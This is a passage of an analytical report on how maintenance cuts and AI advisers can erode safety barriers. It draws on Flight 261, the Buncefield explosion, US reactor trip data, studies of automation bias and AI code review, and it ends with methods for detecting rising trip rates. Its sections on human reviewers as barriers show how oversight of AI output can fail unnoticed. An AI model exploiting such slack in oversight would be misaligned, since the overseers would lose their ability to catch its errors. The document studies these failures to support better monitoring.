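The investigators found no effective grease on the working part of the screw. The mechanic who had last greased it, four months earlier, thought the job took about an hour, but according to Boeing's documents and testimony it takes more than four person-hours. Alaska's other MD-80s had the same eight-month interval, and most did not wear excessively, so the NTSB accepted that a proper greasing lasted eight months. The longer interval contributed to the crash by making a bad greasing more dangerous. One missed greasing left the screw without fresh grease for 1,000 hours in 1987, and for about 5,100 hours from 1996.

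According to the FAA's summary of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. A mechanic could have greased the assembly on schedule without much grease getting through, and a shorter interval would have helped only if someone had noticed the blockage.

Other airlines' experience also counts against blaming the interval alone. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) compared inspections after the crash. Alaska had reportable problems on six of its 34 MD-80s, and five of those failed the wear test. US Airways, which also greased its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, had no reportable problems on 62 aircraft. If both airlines had been equally prone to problems, the chance of all six being Alaska's would have been about 1 in 700. Something other than the greasing interval must have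 made the difference, and the quality of the greasing is the obvious candidate.

A simple record of wear could have revealed the problem in 1997. The designers had expected a jackscrew to show 0.0265 inch of play after 30,000 flight hours. This aircraft had at least 0.033 inch after 17,699 hours, if the measurements were right. The rule required only that the play be within the limit, and it was. The NTSB later recommended that airlines calculate a wear rate for each aircraft, and that the FAA set a check interval that gives at least two chances to find dangerous wear.

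Flight 261 differs from the turbine example because the jackscrew was itself critical to safety, so nobody had a good reason to treat its maintenance as low-stakes. The FAA reviewed or approved the 1996 extensions. A plant might well give a list of turbine tasks less scrutiny.

### Buncefield

Before the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, staff had got used to an unreliable instrument, which left safety dependent on a barrier that did not work. The case is relevant here even though the explosion did not result from a maintenance plan.

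Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank and the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, explains how Tank 912 overflowed.

A gauge measured the level in the tank, displayed it in the control room, and triggered three alarms as the level rose. As a backup, an independent high-level switch was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines if the tank became too full. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The display stayed flat, and none of the three alarms could sound because they all relied on the same reading. The switch failed too, and by 5.37 petrol was running out of the vents in the roof.

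#### More fuel and less slack

Buncefield handled four times as much fuel as it had in the late 1960s. Much of the increase came in 2002, when a neighbouring terminal closed and the depot took over its business. Tanks had less spare room, so staff had to divert deliveries from one tank to another. Two of the three pipelines were controlled from elsewhere, and the supervisors could not see directly whether fuel was flowing through them or how fast. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

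The supervisors coped by filling tanks until an alarm sounded. Each of the eight used the alarms differently. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm. Because alarms meant to warn of an upset had become part of ordinary filling, only the independent switch was left to respond to a real upset.

#### Fourteen small repairs

Between 31 August and 11 December 2005, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, who never properly identified the cause. Each time somebody got the gauge moving, the fault looked fixed and the tank went back to normal, without anyone formally deciding that an unreliable gauge was acceptable.

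Staff did not consistently record the faults in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. One supervisor asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauge had become unreliable. Supervisors had also brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full.

The existing switch had been out of action since a test. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position afterwards, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. The usual formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that each test leaves the barrier working. Here the test left the switch disabled, so testing more often would not have helped.

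As an invented example, suppose a gauge sticks once a week, always while the tank is filling, and supervisors notice 49 of the roughly 50 potential overflows each year. The switch then has to prevent the remaining one. A working switch with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 would allow an overflow about once a century, while a failed switch would allow one every year.

The COMAH Competent Authority describes how the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot depend more on the other. Managers never looked at the two together. They had also kept tanks in use without working switches before. Tank 912 stayed in use for about three months in 2004 after staff knew its previous switch was broken, and the busy Tank 911 ran without a switch for at least nine months.

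The next barrier, a wall around the tank meant to hold any spilled liquid, also leaked. Staff had seen leaks in its joints before the accident, but nobody had repaired them.

#### The available warnings

Counting how often the gauge stuck would have been enough to prompt an investigation. On the night itself, comparing the tank's level with the fuel being delivered would have given the supervisors up to two and a half hours' warning. The technology to raise an alarm for this kind of mismatch existed, but accounts differ on whether the installed gauge system had it. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the system could raise such an alarm. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed system already had this function, but nobody appears to have set it up correctly for Tank 912.

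Buncefield seems to show that an organisation can come to rely more on a weak safeguard without trying to save money. It is weaker evidence about cost-cutting than about this shift in reliance, because the judge who sentenced the companies said that cost-cutting was not a major feature of the prosecution's case, and blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

### The long fall in US reactor trips

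If selective maintenance usually made upsets more frequent, US nuclear plants should have had more of them over the past few decades. Many plants moved away from fixed schedules, ranked equipment by importance, and serviced the less important items less often. At Salem, for example, the overhaul interval for the circulating water pumps had already doubled before the AI project began. Yet the counts by Johnson and Ma show large falls in every common type of initiating event:

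| Initiating event | Rate per reactor-year, 1988–2012 | Rate per reactor-year, 2013–2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transient, boiling-water reactor | 1.20 | 0.49 | 59% |
| General transient, pressurised water reactor | 1.14 | 0.48 | 58% |
| Loss of main feedwater | 0.089 | 0.028 | 69% |
| Loss of the condenser, boiling-water reactor | 0.20 | 0.042 | 79% |
| Loss of the condenser, pressurised water reactor | 0.073 | 0.024 | 68% |
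| Loss of offsite power | 0.033 | 0.019 | 44% |

Losses of feedwater and of the condenser fell more than general transients did, even though feedwater pumps and condensers are on the turbine side, where a plant looking for savings might cut maintenance first. Loss of offsite power, which often starts in the grid or with bad weather, fell least. This suggests that plants got better at looking after their own equipment, including equipment without a safety classification.

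The improvement has lasted. NukeWorker has logged 779 scrams since 2011, including 19 in roughly the first half of 2026. It logged an average of 41 a year over the last five full years, so the average from 2011 to 2020 must have been about 55. The fleet shrank by about a tenth over this period, which explains only part of the drop.

#### Possible reasons for the fall

The counts do not show what caused the change. The usual explanations include better sharing of operating experience after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, more reliable feedwater controls, and the removal of parts whose failure alone could trip a plant. Another is the Maintenance Rule, which took effect in 1996 and required owners to watch for equipment that caused scrams. Some poorly performing plants also closed. More selective maintenance may also have contributed by avoiding work that would have introduced faults.

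Lost revenue also gave owners a reason to prevent reactor trips, which can cost far more than one day's output. According to NukeWorker, reactors over the last five years took about 11 days on average to return to full power after a trip.

#### After the cost-cutting programme

In the late 2010s, the US nuclear industry ran a cost-cutting programme called Delivering the Nuclear Promise, which encouraged plants to drop low-value maintenance. Reactor trips did not become more frequent. Calculated from totals published by Johnson and Ma, the rate of general transients at pressurised water reactors fell from about 0.6 per reactor-year in 2013–2015 to 0.42 in 2016–2020, and stayed at about that level in 2021–2022.

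The same data are less reassuring about main feedwater, which US plants lost 14 times from 2013 to 2019 and 11 times from 2020 to 2022. The rate per reactor-year nearly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.042. With so few events, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about 8 per cent of the time, and a search through sixteen categories is likely to find at least one that looks bad. Johnson and Ma found no significant trend in feedwater losses over the ten years. The causes of the 11 recent losses would still be worth knowing, because feedwater pumps can both start an upset and help to end one.

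The published totals do not show whether plants that cut maintenance trip more often than plants that do not. Johnson and Ma sorted trips by the first fault and by the equipment the plant lost, but did not record whether somebody had postponed or deleted the task that would have prevented the fault. An individual event report may list poor maintenance as a cause, but a handful of such reports would not be enough to compare the two groups of plants. To do that, researchers would have to match each plant's trips to the changes in its maintenance schedule, including changes that caused no trouble.

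The effects of cuts may also take years to appear, as in the forty-pump example. If a plant moved a pump overhaul from six years to nine in 2018, some pumps would not pass their old deadline until 2024. The scram counts since then show no obvious rise, but because of the delay, 2022 is too early to end the analysis.

#### Fewer challenges, but not clearly better barriers

Trip counts measure only how often plants need their safety barriers. The NRC also tracks accident precursors over ten years, and it separates initiating events from "degraded conditions", in which safety equipment was impaired for a time whether or not the plant needed it. Precursors that began with an initiating event became significantly less common, but there was no significant trend in degraded conditions or in precursors involving failures of emergency diesel generators.

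These results show an improvement in the challenge rate. They do not show that the barriers improved as much, or that they deteriorated. Degraded conditions are harder to count than trips, and less testing could make the barriers look better even as they get worse.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gave an influential explanation of why sensible people would let a barrier decay. Jens Rasmussen worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where he and his colleagues first designed control and safety systems for hazardous plants and gradually extended their studies to operators, managers and regulators.

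He pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The company loses too much money if they cross the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if they cross the second, and an error or accident may occur if they cross the third, which is the limit of acceptable performance. Rules leave workers a good deal of freedom within the space, and they try out small variations in how they do the job. Managers push them away from financial failure, and the workers themselves look for ways to save effort. Over time, both pressures move them towards the third boundary.

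People might stop if they could see the safety margin shrinking, but in a system with several layers of defence, a breach of one layer has no immediate, visible effect. How far one person can safely go also depends on what other people, perhaps in another department, have done to the other layers. Rasmussen concluded that where pressure to save money dominates, the defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time". An ordinary variation in someone's behaviour may then trigger an accident.

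His main example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people dealt with the ship's stability, its passenger numbers, the loads on its trucks, the design of the berth and the pressure to sail on time. Each was trying to work efficiently, and none could see from their own job how the decisions would combine.

Rasmussen doubted that extra margin alone would solve the problem, since people tend to adapt and use it up. He preferred making the boundary visible and letting people learn to work near it. He argued that safety campaigns can counter the drift, but only while they continue.

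#### How well the account fits

Flight 261 clearly shows these hidden effects. The airline could keep lengthening the greasing interval for eight years because a well-greased screw tolerated it and because the end play check was there as a backup to catch wear. Meanwhile, the airline also lengthened the interval between those checks, as part of a different package of changes. Anyone reviewing one change could have relied on the other task as a safeguard without asking whether that task was changing too.

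The idea of making a safety boundary visible is harder to apply to this case. Alaska's greasing interval of about 2,550 hours was well within the manufacturer's recommendation of 3,600. A manager who checked would have been reassured, because the recommended limit had moved as well. A visible boundary helps only if the people who maintain it remember why it was there, and the group that moved this one had not considered the earlier recommendation.

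At Buncefield, the supervisors adapted to growing pressure much as Rasmussen described, and the gauge and the switch each made the other's weakness harder to notice. Staff saw the gauge fail about once a week but did not consider the failures together. The padlock was missing because the supplier and its customer misunderstood each other, which could have happened at a depot under no pressure. Rasmussen's account is better at explaining why nobody noticed how exposed the depot had become than why the switch did not work.

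US reactors are the hardest case for his account. They have many layers of defence and owners under pressure to cut costs, so they should be especially prone to drift, yet they trip less than half as often as they used to. His account could still be right if drift happens mainly where its effects are hidden. A reactor trip is expensive and immediately visible, so the owner quickly learns when maintenance cuts have gone too far, whereas a fault in a backup pump can go unnoticed. The NRC figures, which show falling initiating events and no clear trend in degraded conditions, are at least consistent with this.

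This reading is hard to prove wrong, because it predicts drift when things get worse and good feedback when they get better. It does suggest where to look for problems. An AI adviser that causes frequent turbine trips will probably annoy its owner enough to be corrected. An adviser whose recommendations slowly weaken redundant pumps, standby equipment or protective relays could go uncorrected for much longer, because the plant may run normally until several of them fail together.

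### The trouble with learning from accidents

Both accidents came to light because people were hurt. Rasmussen also drew on disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Investigators who start from an accident can nearly always find an earlier decision that made it more likely, but they rarely study companies that made the same decision and had no accident.

Suppose 100 airlines lengthen a greasing interval and two have crashes as a result. Both investigations will find a lengthened interval, so the decision will look deadly, even though the other 98 airlines had no such crash. Judging the decision requires information about those 98 and about airlines that kept the old interval. The comparison between Alaska and US Airways is valuable for this reason, although it covers only two airlines and cannot separate the effect of the interval from that of the quality of the work.

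The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The mechanics who saw a reading of 0.040 inch in 1997 had a written limit, five lower readings from the repeat check, and no way of knowing which aircraft would crash. Investigators also have little reason to examine jackscrews that gave similar readings and then wore normally.

Relying on accidents as evidence can also make load shifts seem rarer than they are. Barriers usually work, so most load shifts should end without an accident. If the high-level switch on Tank 912 had closed the valves on 11 December 2005, the depot would have had an interrupted delivery and another stuck gauge to free. The bad padlock practice might have continued on other tanks, and the regulators would probably never have counted how often the gauge had stuck.

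## What happens when the barrier is a person who checks

An AI adviser can seem low-stakes because an engineer, doctor or programmer reviews its recommendations. That reviewer is also a safety barrier. Each wrong recommendation is a challenge to the barrier, and the share that the reviewer misses is the barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD). A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors has a PFD of 0.1.

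Unlike a relief valve, which opens only when pressure gets too high, a reviewer has to read every recommendation, because nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. An AI adviser can therefore overload a reviewer just by producing more to read, even if it makes no mistakes. A reviewer who has read several hundred good recommendations may also read the next one less carefully.

### How waiting times grow with workload

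Take one reviewer who deals with items in the order they arrive. The items arrive at random and some take longer than others. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the standard formula for a single-server queue gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

When the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, an item waits four times as long as a review takes. If 10 per cent more items arrive, the reviewer is busy 88 per cent of the time and the wait rises to 7.3 times the length of a review. If a review takes half an hour, the wait grows from two hours to three hours and 40 minutes. At 95 per cent it would be nine and a half hours, and at 100 per cent the queue would grow without limit.

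Small savings in review time help just as much. If the AI also prepared the items so well that each took 10 per cent less time, the reviewer would be busy 79 per cent of the time, and the wait would fall to about an hour and three-quarters, slightly less than at the start.

The formula assumes that reviewers work at the same pace however long the queue is, but people hurry when it grows. To handle 10 per cent more items without working longer hours, a reviewer has to spend about 9 per cent less time on each. Waiting times then stay normal, and a manager who watches only the queue won't notice any change. Reviewers will miss more errors, though, and those errors may never be found.

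### AI triage in radiology

AI can also lengthen the wait for some items without adding any work. Triage software in radiology looks for signs of one urgent condition and moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such devices, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues.

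Suppose a radiologist is busy 80 per cent of the time, needs half an hour per scan, and finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one. Without the software, everyone waits two hours on average. If the software flags a fifth of the scans, those patients wait 29 minutes and the others wait two hours and 23 minutes. The overall average is still two hours. That is a good trade if the flagged patients are the urgent ones, but a patient with an urgent condition that the software doesn't look for waits longer.

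Mastrianni and colleagues simulated this for strokes. One device detected blocked major arteries in the brain, but none detected subdural haemorrhage, a kind of bleeding under the skull. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, patients with subdural haemorrhage waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average. When the device was so sensitive that it also flagged many healthy people, the extra wait grew to about 50 minutes. Adding a second device, for subdural haemorrhage, shortened these patients' wait instead of lengthening it. But patients with a third condition, subarachnoid haemorrhage, waited significantly longer when they were added to the simulation without a device of their own.

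The time saved for patients with blocked arteries was always greater than the delay for those with subdural bleeding. An earlier FDA model, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), found that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. In the newer simulations, delays to other patients were also largest when the department was busy. Researchers have checked the simpler one-device model against real data, but the results for several devices at once have not yet been confirmed clinically. A hospital that measured waiting times only for the condition its device detects would see only the benefit, much as the turbine manager sees only the savings on maintenance.

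### How a better adviser can let more errors through

Suppose 100 errors a year reach a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of them, so 10 get through. An AI adviser then halves the number of errors to 50, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only 70 per cent, so 15 get through. Failures rise by half because the reviewer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) triples, from 10 to 30 per cent, while the number of errors only halves.

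The catch rate could have dropped to 80 per cent without leaving the plant worse off. If the AI had cut the errors from 100 to 10, the reviewer could have stopped checking altogether and no more errors would have got through than before. Less careful checking is therefore a problem only when it outweighs the improvement in the advice.

An AI that eliminates typing mistakes and wrong part numbers leaves the reviewer with errors that look reasonable, which may be harder to catch than those it removed. If so, the catch rate would fall even if the reviewer was as careful as before.

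### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) discusses it as a risk for people who use AI to review nuclear safety documents. He distinguishes errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. He thinks the important question for nuclear reviewers is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

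Much of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. According to Stein, accurate AI advice raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no statistically significant difference.

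So bad advice hurt roughly three to four times as much as good advice helped, using the lower estimate of the benefit. But most advisers give good advice much more often than bad. If these averages held in each case, clinicians would benefit overall as long as less than about a fifth of the advice was bad.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms to rate, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

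Professionals can also be wrong about how they would react. Stein cites simulator research in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

### Trials with newer models

These experiments used planted errors or older software, and language models have improved a great deal since. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using them. In the first, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, in 2025, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

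Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three. This weakens the case for counting the doctor as a safety barrier, because a doctor who reliably caught the AI's errors and left its correct answers alone would have raised the combined score above the AI's own.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when doctors change their minds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

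In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Checking the sources thus helped them reject unsupported errors, but they usually accepted a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely to see support for the AI's answer. The AI also ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the strongest model available. On a larger set of similar questions, GPT-5 with the same search tool got 93 per cent right. A stronger model would give bad advice less often, but its mistakes might be just as convincing.

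Results from pathology are both reassuring and worrying. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI improved pathologists' accuracy, and the pathologists adopted a harmful wrong answer from it in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, while good advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but the experts' estimates were further off when they were rushed. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so that comparison is only descriptive.

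These percentages include all the cases in which the AI was right, so they don't measure how often people caught its errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3 per cent. But they could have made that mistake only in the 48 decisions where they were right and the AI was wrong, and they made it in 35 per cent of those. The 0.2 per cent in the lung trial could mean that the pathologists were very alert or that the AI was hardly ever wrong. Either would be good for those patients, but only alertness would protect them if the AI got worse.

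### AI-written code and the people downstream

Software companies already keep records that show the reviewer's extra load. A programmer who accepts an AI's suggestion usually submits it in a pull request, a batch of changes that a colleague reviews. Automated tests then check for faults, and somebody has to fix any that still reach users. Each suggestion seems low-stakes because these barriers come after it.

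Google's DORA research programme surveys people who work in software. In its 2024 survey, every 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent less throughput (the volume and speed of software delivery) and 7.2 per cent more instability (failed changes and the rework they cause). In the next survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput and better code quality, but still with more instability (Google, 2025). Total failures can rise even when code quality improves, if teams release enough additional code.

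Google looked for evidence that instability matters less when AI also helps teams fix faults quickly, as some people argue, and found none. Instability was associated with worse products and more burnout, regardless of how much AI people used.

Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating costs and returns and includes no new survey. It uses the term "verification tax" for the time programmers spend checking AI-written code, and describes code piling up as it waits for manual security review. According to InfoQ (2026), the guide's sample calculator assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 per cent, costing $344,000 in downtime. These figures are planning assumptions, so they can't confirm the survey results.

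#### What the activity data show

Companies that sell tools to software teams have published measurements of those teams' work. In Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, programmers who used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests. Median review time rose by 91 per cent, and bugs per developer by 9 per cent. On those figures, each pull request had about 45 per cent fewer bugs, but there were more bugs in total. In Faros' 2026 data, review time rose by 441 per cent and bugs by 54 per cent.

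Reviews can take this much longer even when there is only a little more to review. In the single-reviewer queue, if the reviewer starts out busy 80 per cent of the time, 12 per cent more work would raise the total time, waiting plus review, by 91 per cent. About 20 per cent more would raise it by 441 per cent. But a reviewer who was already that busy could not have handled twice as many pull requests in the same way. Teams must have shared the reviews among more people, spent less time on each, or left some of the checking to software.

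Some of the vendor figures are hard to reconcile. Faros' *How to use DORA's AI ROI calculator* reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 per cent, but incidents per month rose by only 57.9 per cent. If both figures came from simple totals, pull requests would have fallen by more than half. Faros may have averaged the two over different groups of teams. The monthly figure is more useful for people who respond to incidents, because it is closer to a challenge rate.

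Pull requests are also getting longer. DX (2026), another vendor, found the average had grown from 42 to 72 lines, and warned that reviewers are more likely to approve long ones without proper scrutiny. Some of the work has also moved to managers. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), a survey by the software company Atlassian found that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do.

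The most recent data, from Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), are more encouraging. They cover more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. The success rate on main branches, the shared versions of the code, had recovered from a five-year low, and programmers were repairing broken ones sooner. Runs included more checks but finished faster. Automated tests had apparently taken on some of the checking, but human review had not become much easier, and unfinished work was building up.

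#### Correlation and cause

These surveys and measurements do not prove that AI caused the extra failures. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also have tighter deadlines or fewer experienced reviewers, and struggling teams may turn to AI because they are behind. AI may also be part of the reason deadlines are tighter, since one programmer told Google that managers now expected more work in less time.

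Controlled studies have mostly examined the programmers themselves. Google cites an experiment by the research organisation METR, using tools from early 2025, in which AI slowed developers down by 19 per cent, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent more efficient. DX refers to more recent causal research in which AI accounted for part of the rise in throughput. So there is some causal evidence that AI gives reviewers more work, but only a correlation between AI and incidents. A much better test would be to give AI tools to randomly chosen teams and count incidents on all teams for a year.

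According to Google Cloud (2025), the pattern arises because more changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated testing and fast feedback. This is plausible, and would mean the same AI can be safe in one company and harmful in another, depending on how much spare capacity each company's barriers have.

### Checking maintenance advice

An engineer who reviews a turbine adviser's recommendations has more time than most of these doctors and programmers, but gets much less feedback. A programmer may learn within days that a change was bad, whereas the effects of an overlong service interval can take years to appear, as with the forty pumps. Staff who rely on software to screen condition reports also get little feedback, because they may never look again at a report the software ranked as minor.

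Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about AI in slow nuclear reviews. He expects the lack of time pressure, written justifications and several layers of review to help. But he expects people to get used to reliable software over months or years, and to lose skills they no longer practise. Adding reviewers may not solve this, because in one experiment teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that automation had failed to flag.

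Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion on important findings before seeing the AI's answer. This is not enough alone, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still gave up many correct answers. Stein also wants software to show its uncertainty and link each finding to its evidence, staff to do some reviews without AI, and a named person to be responsible for each decision.

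To limit the cost, Stein would require the independent opinion only where an undetected error could have serious consequences. That is sensible, but a turbine adviser labelled low-risk would probably be exempt, even if its advice made reactor trips more frequent.

Stein's most useful proposal for such an adviser is to insert deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers find. Tracking how often they reject recommendations is easier but ambiguous, because a falling rejection rate could mean that the software has improved or that the reviewers are reading less carefully. If a plant inserted 50 unwise cancellations into its task lists over a year, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors would find about 45, and one who catches 70 per cent would find about 35. The inserted errors would have to be as plausible as the software's real ones, and someone would have to keep a list of them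 and remove any the reviewers missed before they reached the maintenance schedule.

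## How to detect a rising challenge rate

A plant's accident record cannot show whether AI advice has eroded its safety margin, because the plant will almost certainly never have a core damage accident. In the turbine-trip calculation, the worst case combined more trips with weaker barriers and added 7 × 10⁻⁷ core damage accidents a year at each reactor. If operators at all 94 US reactors followed the same bad advice, there would be an average of one extra accident in about 15,000 years across all the reactors.

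Upsets give much earlier evidence. The same advice would cause about nine extra turbine trips a year across the fleet. But the number of trips also varies by chance from year to year, so analysts need a lot of operating data to detect a real rise.

### How much operating experience it takes

Suppose turbine trips happen independently at a rate of λ per reactor-year. Over n reactor-years, the expected number is λn, and the actual number has a standard deviation of √(λn). An analyst who watches for a rise from λ₀ to λ₁ wants an alarm level that the old rate would rarely reach and the new rate would usually pass. That level has to lie z_α standard deviations above the old expected number and z_β standard deviations below the new one:

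λ₀n + z_α√(λ₀n) = λ₁n − z_β√(λ₁n)

Solving for n gives the approximate amount of experience needed:

n ≈ (z_α√λ₀ + z_β√λ₁)² / (λ₁ − λ₀)²

In the turbine example, the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 trips a year. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm (z_α = 1.645) and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real rise (z_β = 0.84), n is about 143 reactor-years. Over that period the analyst would expect 29 trips at the old rate and 43 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 38 trips.

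A single reactor would need 143 years to detect the increase, far longer than its working life. Ten reactors using the tool would need 14 years, and all 94 US reactors would need about 18 months. Larger increases can be detected sooner, with a doubling to 0.4 trips a year taking about 40 reactor-years.

A plant that wants to check its turbine adviser should count turbine trips separately, because a rise in them is harder to detect in the total for all general transients. An extra 0.1 turbine trips a year is a 50 per cent rise in turbine trips, but at a pressurised water reactor it raises the total by less than a quarter, from 0.43 to 0.53 a year. Detecting the change in the total takes about 286 reactor-years, twice as many as detecting it in turbine trips alone.

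A cumulative sum chart, a standard tool in quality control, can reveal a large rise without waiting for 143 reactor-years of data. It also avoids the excess false alarms that come from checking every month against the same 5 per cent level, where each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The analyst keeps a running score, adding 1 for every turbine trip, subtracting about 0.25 for every reactor-year of operation, and never letting it fall below zero. The score tends to fall if there are 0.2 trips per reactor-year and rise if there are 0.3. The analyst investigates when the score passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

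### The NRC's scram indicators

The NRC already counts trips at every plant. Its Reactor Oversight Process combines inspections with performance indicators, and one group of indicators covers initiating events. NRC guidance (2007) lists a reactor trip due to a turbine trip first among the events this part of the programme is meant to limit.

The main indicator is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or a year at 80 per cent of capacity, over the past four quarters. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in force since January 2025, a plant leaves the green band when this rate rises above 3 and may get extra oversight. It enters the yellow band above 6 and the red band above 25.

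A reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year would score 2.6 after three scrams and 3.5 after four, so it can have three scrams in a year and stay green. At an average of 0.43 scrams a year, it would have four or more in about one year in 1,000. If bad advice raised the average to 0.53, that would happen in about one year in 460, so the indicator would probably never flag the plant in the example.

That is largely by design. The NRC set the threshold of 3 so that about 95 per cent of plants would be green on their past results, and it tied the two higher thresholds to increases in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ a year. The increase in the turbine example is less than a tenth of the smaller figure. The indicator helps the NRC decide when to step in at a plant that is doing much worse than the others. If every plant got slightly worse at once, none would stand out. In March 2026, the NRC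 oversaw 95 reactors, including one that had yet to restart, and placed 90 of them in the highest performance category (NRC, 2026).

#### Complicated scrams

A second indicator counts scrams with complications, such as trouble with main feedwater or with power to the emergency electrical supply. More than one such scram within four quarters moves a plant out of the green band. This indicator is closer than the first to the worst case in the turbine calculation.

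The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, wants to abolish the indicator for complicated scrams. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argues on NEI's behalf that these scrams are rare, that the main indicator already includes them, and that NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway. The definition also causes disputes. Since 2022, four of the eight questions that plants have sent to the NRC about its indicators concerned this one.

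These objections are fair for a single plant, but a count across the fleet could still be valuable. Suppose one turbine trip in 20 has complications. If bad advice only made trips more frequent, complicated trips would rise from 0.01 to 0.015 a year at each reactor, and detecting the increase across 94 reactors would take about 30 years. If the barriers also weakened enough to triple the share with complications, the rate would rise to 0.045, which could be detected across the fleet in about 16 months. Counting plain turbine trips would reveal the higher trip rate about as quickly, but not the weakened barriers.

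NEI has also proposed dropping the Mitigating System Performance Index. It tracks how often important safety systems, including emergency power and backup feedwater, fail or are out of service, and uses the result to estimate the change in core damage frequency. In July 2025, according to the NRC, industry representatives questioned whether the index was still relevant given past performance and the effort it takes. But scram counts could not replace it, because they do not measure the condition of standby equipment. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed both proposals as under review in April, and the white papers' status was on the agenda of an NRC meeting in July.

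### The Baseline Risk Index

A single plant has too few upsets to reveal a small change, so the NRC developed a measure for the whole fleet. *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events*, published in 2007, first compares the yearly number of each type of event with a limit that the number would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. It then weights each type by the probability that one such event leads to core damage. The table gives some of the original values, with the weights for pressurised water reactors.

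| Initiating event | Reactors counted | Expected per year | Yearly limit | Weight per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General transient | Pressurised water | 46.6 | 59 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of the condenser | Pressurised water | 5.0 | 10 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
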